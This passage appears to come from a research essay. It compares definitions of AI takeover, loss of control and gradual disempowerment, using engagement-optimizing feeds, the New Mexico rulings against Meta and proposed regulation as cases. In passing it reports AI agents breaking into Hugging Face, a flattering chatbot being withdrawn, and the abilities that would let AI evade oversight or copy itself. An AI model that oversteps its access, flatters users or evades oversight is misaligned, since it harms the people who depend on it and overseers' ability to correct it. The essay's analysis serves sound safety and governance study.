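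Because of the trap, a company can increase use by making life without the app worse as well as by making the app better. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that X hides full threads from people who have no account and that TikTok hides comments on videos. Engagement rises either way, so a company can't tell from the score which of the two it has done.

But a rule that applies to everyone can end a trap of this kind. By early 2026, 34 US states and the District of Columbia restricted or banned phones in schools, and Australia had barred children under 16 from having social media accounts. The students' problem explains why correction is slow, but not why it would fail in a society that still has an institution able to make binding rules for everyone.

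### Profit and dependence

That body will meet opposition. In April 2026, New Mexico's attorney general asked the court for sweeping changes to Meta's platforms, and Meta threatened to pull Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the state, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*. In March 2024, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state and more than a million adult users. The threat carried weight because many of those adults would miss the apps. Meta has executives and lawyers who can plan such a threat, so no algorithm had to.

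People can give up feeds fairly easily. A student will go without one for a month for about $50, and users in the 2020 election experiments managed with a chronological feed for three months. The benefits office in the imaginary city would find its software harder to give up. Suppose it dismisses its caseworkers after a few years because the software closes cases faster. If the council then switches the software off, nobody gets paid until the city has hired and trained new staff. The council therefore has good reason to leave the program running, even though the program does nothing to resist being switched off.

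In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences imagines an "AI-loyalist" political bloc of entrepreneurs, employees, service firms and others whose income depends on AI. The video makers, advertisers and campaigns that get their audiences from feeds are already a small version of this bloc. Some of them also complain about the ranking, as the Polish and Spanish parties did to Facebook, so they may not be reliable loyalists.

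### Would people fight back?

Ngo generally expects new tools to do more good than harm, and people to stop uses that turn out to be harmful. He admits that the second expectation is less reliable, since plenty of harmful uses continue. But a catastrophe of the kind Christiano describes would do unprecedented damage, so Ngo expects unprecedented support for stopping it. He adds that even the largest companies have little power to resist once politicians and the public turn against them.

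He also asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace bad systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they may run out of time. He found it plausible that society would invest heavily in solutions only five or ten years before AI transformed the world, and said that a poorly directed effort could fail even then. This answer depends on very fast progress in general AI. If society had to deal only with feeds and pricing programs, it would have much more time.

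Jedlička objects more broadly to two 2025 accounts in which people gradually lose influence to AI, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. Jedlička therefore expects backlash in some countries and acceptance in others.

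This is a fair warning against assuming that today's trends will continue until people lose control. It applies less well to Christiano's story, which includes reform movements that fail because people can't agree on what is wrong or what to do about it. Jedlička's examples also show that people can resist a change without correcting it. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Weavers knew which machine had taken their work, but a person who sleeps badly and distrusts the neighbors may not connect either problem with a ranking formula.

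Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail and that people could lose control for good. A suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, or even set a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that failed to correct themselves are not around to be counted.

### What the courts have changed

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a test case about harm to young people's mental health, and in June the court refused to overturn the verdict. Damages from verdicts like this can make pursuing engagement more expensive, but they don't require companies to change their ranking formulas.

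In March 2026, the jury in the first phase of New Mexico's case found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In the second phase, the judge, Biedscheid, could order changes. On August 6, he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, and found that Meta had designed both to maximize engagement even where this harmed teenagers. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

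He also ordered several changes for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- a limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- no push notifications at night or during school hours, apart from messages from people they know and urgent alerts
- like counts hidden unless a parent agrees to show them
- no recommending their accounts to adults they aren't connected with

The last of these restricts what the software may recommend but does not change the score. Biedscheid granted none of the requests about the algorithm itself. He accepted that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to problematic use, but he reasoned that rivals use the same features and that an order against Meta alone could damage the company and send teenagers elsewhere. Meta was in roughly the position of a student who would have to quit TikTok alone. Biedscheid also thought that such an order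 would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

His remaining objection is close to the starting point of Christiano's essay. He wrote that the state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". A court can check whether a teenager has used Instagram for more than 90 hours, but it can't easily check whether a feed serves that teenager well. So the order mostly regulates things a court can count.

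Countable limits can still do some good. A limit of ninety hours a month, or about three hours a day, protects the rest of a teenager's time however good the feed gets. The guaranteed unit of staff time in the earlier office example likewise capped the loss without changing the score. Nothing in the order prevents a teenager from spending a fourth hour a day on TikTok.

The combined $942 million is small for Meta. It is about six days of the company's 2025 profit, which *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) puts at about $60 billion. Meta's shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling. But New Mexico has about 0.6% of the US population. If every state won as much per resident, the total would be around $150 billion, or two and a half years of profit, and Meta might then find it cheaper to change what the feed optimizes.

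That is a distant prospect. In August 2026, a trial was under way in Tennessee, and Meta was preparing for another in Oakland, brought by the first four of 29 states that had sued together. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico ruling, and the attorney general expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026). The company has no deadline for introducing the new safeguards, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

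### Laws about feeds, and the free speech objection

A legislature can bind all the competitors at once. California's law on addictive feeds bars social media companies from showing algorithmic feeds to children without a parent's consent (*Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, Law360). Meta, Google and TikTok have challenged the law, and a federal judge has refused more than once to block it.

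The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies to adults too. Bursztyn and colleagues note that it requires platforms to explain how their recommendations work and to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EU has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, and the official instructions for it in 2024 included addressing addictive, personalized feeds. Offering an optional feed doesn't change the default one. It may also come late for long-time users, because switching off X's algorithm didn't undo its effect on which accounts people followed.

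| Measure | What it changes | Does the feed get a new objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | Money | No |
| New Mexico jury verdict | Money | No |
| New Mexico order | Money, hours, notifications, contacts, warnings | No, the judge refused |
| California's law | Children's access to algorithmic feeds | No, but children without consent lose the optimized feed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Information and choice of feed | Only for users who switch |
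| Australia's age limit | Children's access to accounts | No |

Masnick considers Meta a terrible company but objects to court-ordered design on free speech grounds. In his view, making a platform display warnings is compelled speech, and banning a feature can suppress speech. He also points out that a time limit for minors requires checking every user's age. And people who trust Biedscheid to design an app may not trust the next judge, who might regard all content moderation as harmful.

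Whether this objection applies to the ranking score depends on whether a feed expresses its designers' choices or reflects its users' interests. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges the California law, describes algorithms that the company's employees design to curate other people's posts. On this view, a feed resembles a newspaper's front page. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that the California judge instead called minors' personalized feeds a "mirror" of their own interests.

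Neither picture fits very well. Companies choose the weights in the score, but no editor picks the posts. X's algorithm led people to follow different accounts and shifted some of their opinions, which a mirror wouldn't do. If a company wins the front-page argument that its ranking is speech, it may also have to answer for what the ranking does. In a 2024 case that Biedscheid cites, a federal appeals court treated TikTok's algorithm as the company's own expression and concluded that Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect it.

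### Giving the feed a different score

If regulators or companies did want to change the objective, they would need a replacement. One candidate is bridging, which favors posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose a feed has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. An attack on a politician would get likes from 60% of one group and 4% of the other, while a story about a flood rescue would get likes from 28% of each. A feed that maximizes likes would show the attack, which averages 32%. If each post is instead scored by the lower of the two groups' percentages, the rescue story wins by 28 to 4. Showing it instead of the attack reduces likes by an eighth.

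On real platforms, the loss of engagement looks small, and so does the benefit. Stray and colleagues' trial included a bridging ranking, which added posts likely to appeal to both parties. Pooled together, the trial's five rankings reduced hostility by 0.03 standard deviations and changed daily use by less than half a minute on each platform. The bridging ranking alone may have done better or worse.

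Bridging is a proxy too, and people would learn to exploit it. Left and right may both enjoy an attack on some third group, such as foreigners or bankers, and a bridging score would reward it. Posts about an injustice that only one side recognizes would rank low. Ranking by what users say they want to see made Twitter's feed less angry, but partly by hiding the other side's posts. A platform could combine several such scores and keep checking the results, but someone would have to judge which mixture was better.

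Companies change their objectives when the change also suits them. Google cut back its mobile search ads, OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot, and Facebook accepted less time on the site in 2018 because it feared losing users. But Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss in the new metric to fix the ranking of political posts. These cases suggest that companies correct the drift quickly when the harm threatens their business, and that otherwise the pressure to correct it has to come from outside.

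### When would drift become irreversible?

Drift can become permanent if the difficulty of removing the system grows faster than the visible harm. Suppose a program does 3 units of harm in its first year, and the yearly harm then rises by 1 unit each year. Replacing the program in the first year would itself do 12 units of harm, and growing dependence raises that figure by 20% a year. Voters replace the program if they think five more years of harm at the current rate would be worse than the harm from replacing it.

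| Year | Five years of harm | Cost of replacement | Voters who see all the harm | Voters who see half of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | Replace | Keep |
| 5 | 35 | 25 | Replace | Keep |
| 9 | 55 | 52 | Replace | Keep |
| 10 | 60 | 62 | Keep | Keep |

Voters who see all the harm have nine years to act. Voters who see only half of it never replace the program, even after a scandal reveals the rest in year ten, because by then replacement no longer seems worth the trouble. If dependence on the program stopped growing in year ten, even voters who see half the harm would replace it in year 23. Poor perception alone therefore causes a long delay, but the drift becomes permanent only if the program also keeps getting harder to replace.

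It could keep rising if the alternatives disappear. In the imaginary city, that would mean the caseworkers have retired, the paper records are gone, and every neighboring city runs the same software. History suggests that such lock-in is rarely absolute. Jedlička mentions that the United States replaced more than twenty incompatible railway gauges with a single standard, although the Civil War did much to bring this about.

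Competition between countries could have the same effect. A state can regulate every feed within its borders, but no authority can make all governments slow down at once. If giving up the software meant military or economic defeat, a country might keep it even though its people saw the harm clearly. Software that runs factories, logistics or armies might create this kind of pressure, though feeds don't.

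The people deciding on a correction must also still be able to judge the system independently. They lose this ability if they learn about its effects mainly through the system itself, or if its owners control the researchers and officials who are supposed to check it. Christiano imagined an extreme case in which everything looks fine to people because they can no longer perceive or influence what happens outside their own surroundings. In a milder case, enough time passes that nobody remembers life before the system, so people surveyed about their satisfaction have little to compare it with.

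## Is the outcome a takeover, a loss of control or another kind of risk?

Suppose the imaginary city's software has become too expensive to replace, and most residents dislike how the city works but can't change it. No program has ever disobeyed an order. This wouldn't count as an AI takeover under most definitions, or as losing control of an AI under several official ones. But the residents have lost control if control means being able to choose goals for their city and reach them.

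Two cases help compare the definitions. The first is today's feeds, which affect people's habits and sometimes their opinions, and which companies, courts and legislatures can still change. The second is the full scenario, in which the city's situation has spread across the world, with only narrow systems and no realistic way to reverse it.

### Seizing power and losing it

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales limits the word "takeover" to cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He also mentions that people could put AI to work in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape, which is close to the full scenario. He considers this a form of disempowerment worth thinking about, but he doesn't count it as a takeover and leaves it out of his analysis.

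AI systems could gain power without people losing any. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients live longer. Power over other people is more worrying, but even that can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore separates three things that people might lose:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Roughly, they can make people act as they otherwise wouldn't, without regard for those people's interests.
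- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Today's feeds come closest to domination. A feed gets some people to watch for longer than they want, and its score doesn't measure whether this is good for them. But users can close the app and the company can change the score, so the company has most of the power. Feeds don't incapacitate most of their users, and the judges and politicians who argue about them still have influence.

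The full scenario could involve disenfranchisement, but only if no human has any influence left. Bales counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence. If a few executives could redirect the software but don't want to, humanity as a whole is not disenfranchised, however little say everybody else has. The executives would have to be stuck too, perhaps because any company that changed its score would lose its customers to one that didn't. Critch's agent-agnostic processes are traps of this kind.

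People might also keep their influence but want whatever the feeds have taught them to want. Bales doesn't call this disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

Bales expects the worst outcomes mainly from systems with broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. A trading program has such a goal if it is meant to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A program that only has to advise on a particular trade within the next minute has little reason to take over a civilization. A click predictor is much more like the second program. But in his footnotes, Bales concedes that many systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to. He compares them to locusts, which can strip a landscape although each one eats very little. He writes that working out how so many systems would interact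 needs a separate paper, so his analysis leaves the narrow scenario open.

### Losing control of an AI

Policy researchers usually define loss of control by what happens to an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. A program that sets gasoline prices isn't general-purpose, and its owner can usually constrain it by changing a setting.

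The current wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similar. At least one general-purpose AI system must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, the system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gave it the chance. The relevant abilities include deceiving people, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers, none of which a feed needs to keep people up at night.

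A footnote in the same report separates this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so much for decisions or other important functions, that they lose control. The passive kind fits the city well, but the report's chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both kinds, but its definition still requires "advanced" AI operating outside human control with no clear way to regain it, and it is debatable whether a program that closes benefit cases is advanced.

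A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly defines loss of control more briefly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system (UN, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel was examining how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, said three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. A feed trained for watch time arguably meets all three in a small way, since watch time differs from what users want, the feed is good at raising it, and the company allows it to. But the company can also stop the feed, so the panel's definition doesn't apply.

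Whether people can "stop" the software in the full scenario is less clear. Someone at the benefits office could switch the program off, but then nobody would get paid. The phrase "extremely costly" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* might cover this, but the report's definition is limited to general-purpose AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition, partly to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophic cases. It adds that a permanent loss of control could leave people completely marginalized rather than extinct.

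The narrow scenario can therefore fall outside the definition even if it is just as severe. Suppose the city replaced its benefits program with a general-purpose agent that was also scored on closed cases and was just as hard to remove. Claimants might notice no difference, but the situation would be much closer to meeting the official definition of loss of control.

### Losing the ability to set and reach goals

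*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin and three colleagues, defines control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest, so power over the fields isn't enough. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI only has to disrupt the means they use to reach their goals.

Chin and colleagues think that staying in control takes four things. The imaginary city has trouble with all of them:

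- **Setting and changing goals.** Residents feel that something is wrong but can't agree on what they want instead.
- **A working control loop,** which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The mayor's dashboard shows only rising scores, so the sensing fails.
- **Requisite variety,** or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A council that meets once a month can't keep up with software that tests a new web page every day.
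- **Alignment between the parts and the whole.** The benefits program closes cases, while residents want it to help people who qualify.

One group can have control in this sense while another doesn't. The companies that sell the city its software may be setting and reaching their goals very well. The residents could still lose control, even though every program does what its owner trained it to do.

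The term "loss of control" is inconveniently broad, since even a town that keeps missing its recycling target has lost some control. To compare this kind of loss with a takeover, we have to look at the highest level of control, which is humanity's ability to choose its long-run direction and later change its mind. Today's feeds haven't taken that ability away, but in the full scenario humanity loses it.

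People have deliberately changed large parts of their societies, for instance by outlawing child labor. In the full scenario they could no longer do this, so they would lose control they once had. Some critics reply that humanity never had control to lose. They have a point, since nobody ever chose the world economy as a whole, but people did choose many of the changes within it.

### Catastrophes that build up slowly

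*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent machine wiping people out. An accumulative risk builds through smaller harms, including manipulation, false information, surveillance and cyberattacks. These harms weaken institutions and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. For example, years of AI-written rumors might leave people distrusting their banks and their government. A cyberattack on a few banks could then start a panic that no official had the credibility to calm.

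Feeds could contribute to this by spreading rumors, and no machine has to seek power for it to happen. But Kasirzadeh's path ends with a triggering event and a collapse, and Christiano's first story has neither. Christiano's second story has a trigger but also requires AI systems that seek influence. Kasirzadeh's account therefore starts somewhat like Christiano's first story and ends somewhat like the second. The difference matters for prevention because backup systems and cash reserves can help a society survive a shock, but they do little against a gradual loss of control without one.

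Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of influence that needs no shock. Their argument has six claims:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments. These mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate choices such as voting and shopping, and the systems' dependence on human work and thought.
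3. If the systems depend less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can spend its profits on changing the law, and the new law can then increase its profits.
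6. If enough of the systems go wrong together, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. Kulveit and colleagues say that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that about 60% of the economy goes to paying for labor. Most people can buy coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. A government funded by taxes on wages also has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and reasonably content. If AI did the work, companies and governments would need people much less.

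Narrow systems are unlikely to replace most workers. Labor's share of the US economy has stayed near 60% for more than a century, even as machines took over many specific tasks. The calculator automated arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking, including the jobs they would otherwise move into. A huge collection of narrow systems might replace most workers too, but someone would have to build another system whenever a new kind of job appeared.

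Dependence on people probably limits how bad the narrow scenario can get. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst societies in history depended on people, which left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that couldn't meet basic needs. If the city's software still depends on nurses, electricians and taxpayers, the city has to keep them alive and fairly cooperative, and they can go on strike.

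The fourth claim, the proxy argument, requires only that a system already rewards something harmful and that software gets better at earning the reward. A feed that gets better at holding attention fits this well. Gradual disempowerment therefore includes the narrow scenario as one part, but its drastic conclusion depends mainly on people being replaced. Jedlička's objection that societies organize against such changes can be raised against both this account and Kasirzadeh's.

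Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People who are relatively disempowered may stay rich while they influence a shrinking share of the economy. People who are absolutely disempowered can't afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Narrow systems could plausibly cause something like relative disempowerment, which also resembles Christiano's first story. Absolute disempowerment would require machines to run much of the economy for their own purposes.

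*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint separate from extinction and the collapse of civilization. People could be numerous and prosperous, but they would have no meaningful influence on where civilization goes and no realistic way of ever regaining it. AI doing work that people used to do is therefore not enough. The full scenario meets both conditions only because we have assumed that people can't regain their influence, which is the hardest part of the scenario to establish.

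### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, proposed the idea of structural risk in a 2019 article for Lawfare. They argued that technology can cause harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions, as well as through misuse or accidental failure, the two usual explanations. One of their examples is the European railroads before the First World War. According to some historians, the tightly linked timetables pushed governments to mobilize quickly and completely, which made a war more likely and larger even though the trains ran as planned and nobody had to misuse them.

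Facebook's 2018 score had an effect of this kind if it led Polish and Spanish parties to campaign more harshly. The feed worked as its designers had specified. The parties were using it to reach voters, but the reward for attacking an opponent had changed.

"Structural risk" is probably the best description of how the narrow scenario causes harm. But the term covers harms of very different severity, from a feed that makes campaigns slightly nastier to a permanent loss of self-government, so a complete description also needs a label for the outcome.

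| Definition | What it requires | Today's feeds | Full scenario with narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, Bales | AI systems actively seize power and so disempower humanity | No | No |
| Domination, Bales | AI systems hold illegitimate power over people | Slightly, but companies hold most of the power | Partly, depending on how much power the owners keep |
| Incapacitation, Bales | People can't build good lives | Not for most users | Possible but not necessary |
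| Disenfranchisement, Bales | Humans lack influence over civilization's direction | No | Yes, if the systems' owners are stuck too |
| Loss of control, Somani and colleagues | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI | No | No |
| Active loss of control, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI is outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
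| Passive loss of control, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over-reliance on widely used AI undermines human control | To a small degree | Yes |
| Loss of control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Advanced AI is outside human control, with no clear way back | No | Only if narrow systems count as advanced |
| Loss of control, UN panel | People can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | No | Debatable, because people could stop it at great cost |
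| Loss of control, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | People can't set attainable goals and reliably reach them | For some people, in small matters | Yes |
| Decisive risk, Kasirzadeh | An abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline | No | No |
| Accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh | Small harms weaken society until a trigger causes permanent collapse | They may contribute | Only if a collapse follows |
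| Gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues | AI displaces people from work and decisions until they can't influence outcomes | No | The outcome may fit, but the main cause doesn't |
| Permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | People lose their influence and any realistic means of regaining it | No | Yes, by assumption |
| Structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Technology changes people's situation in a way that leads to harm | Yes | Yes |

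### Would there be robot armies?

Carl Shulman complained in a comment under *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording misleads readers into thinking his stories involve no seizure of military power. The LessWrong summary *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"* attributes the exchange to Shulman and Christiano. Shulman cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first story as human irrelevance and not exactly extinction. He argued that any effective army would be robotic by the time the stories take place, and that AI systems in conflict with humanity would control military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united.

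Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the second story. In the first story, where the only problem is specifying goals, he didn't consider them a short-term concern, but he expected a robot takeover shortly afterward. He had concentrated on the earlier period because he saw it as the last chance to prevent disaster, and he wrote that the real failure has already happened by the time robots are killing people.

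Shulman's correction therefore applies to what Christiano meant, but not to a world of narrow systems, because a feed or a pricing program can't command an army. An army could buy narrow targeting software, but its officers would still decide whom to fight.

### Is "takeover" the right word?

The argument for calling the full scenario a takeover is based on its result. Humanity no longer decides where society goes. That depends instead on the scores that AI systems optimize, and the many people who object can't change it. Suppose a country's ministers handed one decision after another to the army until it ran everything. Citizens would probably say the army had taken over, even if no general had planned it.

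Shulman's comments add a second argument, that a partial loss of control would be unstable. He argues that if people had reasonably well-aligned AI, they would use it to undo problems such as feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they could no longer undo such problems, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. A society that can't fix its feeds might also be unable to keep dangerous general agents out of its government, so the drift could be the first stage of an ordinary takeover.

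A click predictor differs from an army that runs a country because it can use its influence over how people spend their evenings only to get clicks. The army can use its position for many purposes, such as starting a war, raising taxes or holding an election. Bales uses "power" in roughly this sense, for things like money and technology that help many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals. The money a click predictor earns belongs to the company. If the company's owners use that money to rule everyone else, then people have taken over with the help of AI, which Bales treats as a separate danger.

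Shulman's instability argument depends on more capable AI arriving later. That may well happen, but the takeover would then come from general agents. As long as the systems are narrow, the case against calling the outcome a "takeover" is stronger. "Passive loss of control" is more accurate, and "permanent disempowerment" fits if the loss cannot be reversed. In Christiano's version, however, the systems understand the world well and a robot takeover soon follows, so "takeover" is a fair name for how it ends.

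### What depends on the label

Safeguards against an escaping AI would do little for the imaginary city. Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detecting a loss of control, clear rules for when to escalate, and ways to contain a system quickly. They also want governments to track computing power and better protect model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the AI. These precautions make sense against an agent that hides or copies itself, but the benefits program isn't hiding, and isolating it from the internet would only stop the payments. The city would benefit more from independent surveys of claimants, a few caseworkers who can still do the job by hand, and a contract that lets the council change the score.

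*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) adapts an established method of safety analysis to AI by looking for ways a controller can lose control of a system. It focuses on a simple arrangement and doesn't fully address several harder ones, including systems with no single controller. The full scenario is an extreme example of such a system, because no person or office controls all the feeds, prices and benefits.

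The label "loss of control" can also carry legal duties. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control and include obligations. As its name suggests, the European code isn't aimed at a program that can only rank videos. Apollo Research, where Stix works, warns that officials have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term. Stix and colleagues propose judging cases by their severity and duration. By that standard, a slow drift could rank high even though no single day looks like an emergency.

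A good reason to keep the official term narrow is that an emergency team responding to every addictive app won't be ready for an AI copying itself across the internet. But someone then has to be responsible for passive loss of control. Consumer agencies, competition authorities and courts already deal with parts of it, usually one company or product at a time.

Calling the outcome a takeover can make the software look like the culprit, although people chose the score it optimizes, bought it and kept it running. Calling it a "structural risk" can blame the situation instead, which lets each company point to its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that responsibility for general-purpose AI is spread across developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.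 Responsibility for narrow systems is in one respect easier to assign, since a feed or a pricing program usually has an identifiable owner who knows what it is scored on.

Even so, the harm may be too spread out for a court to assign to any one company. The New Mexico judge could hold Meta responsible because it was a substantial factor in the harm to teenagers. If 1,000 companies each caused a thousandth of a city's problems, probably none of them would be a substantial factor. Legislators could still tax or ban the harmful practice for all of them, without proving how much damage each one did.

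Whether aligning individual systems would help depends on whose wishes they follow. The pricing software at the German gas stations raised its owners' margins, so aligning it more closely with the owners would not have helped drivers. A feed that served its users' considered wishes would be an improvement, and if every feed did so, much of their combined influence would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Their reasoning is even more convincing for narrow systems, which can't warn a designer that the intention was a mistake.

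Shutting down a single system could prevent a takeover by one powerful AI if people acted early enough, but it would do much less against drift shared by many narrow optimizers. In the earlier model of 10,000 systems, switching one off removes 0.05 of the 500 units of shared drift. A rule that weakened every system's shared push by a tenth would remove 50 units, as much as switching off 1,000 systems, and everyone could keep using the software. Shutting down one system may matter more in small markets, such as towns with only two gas stations.
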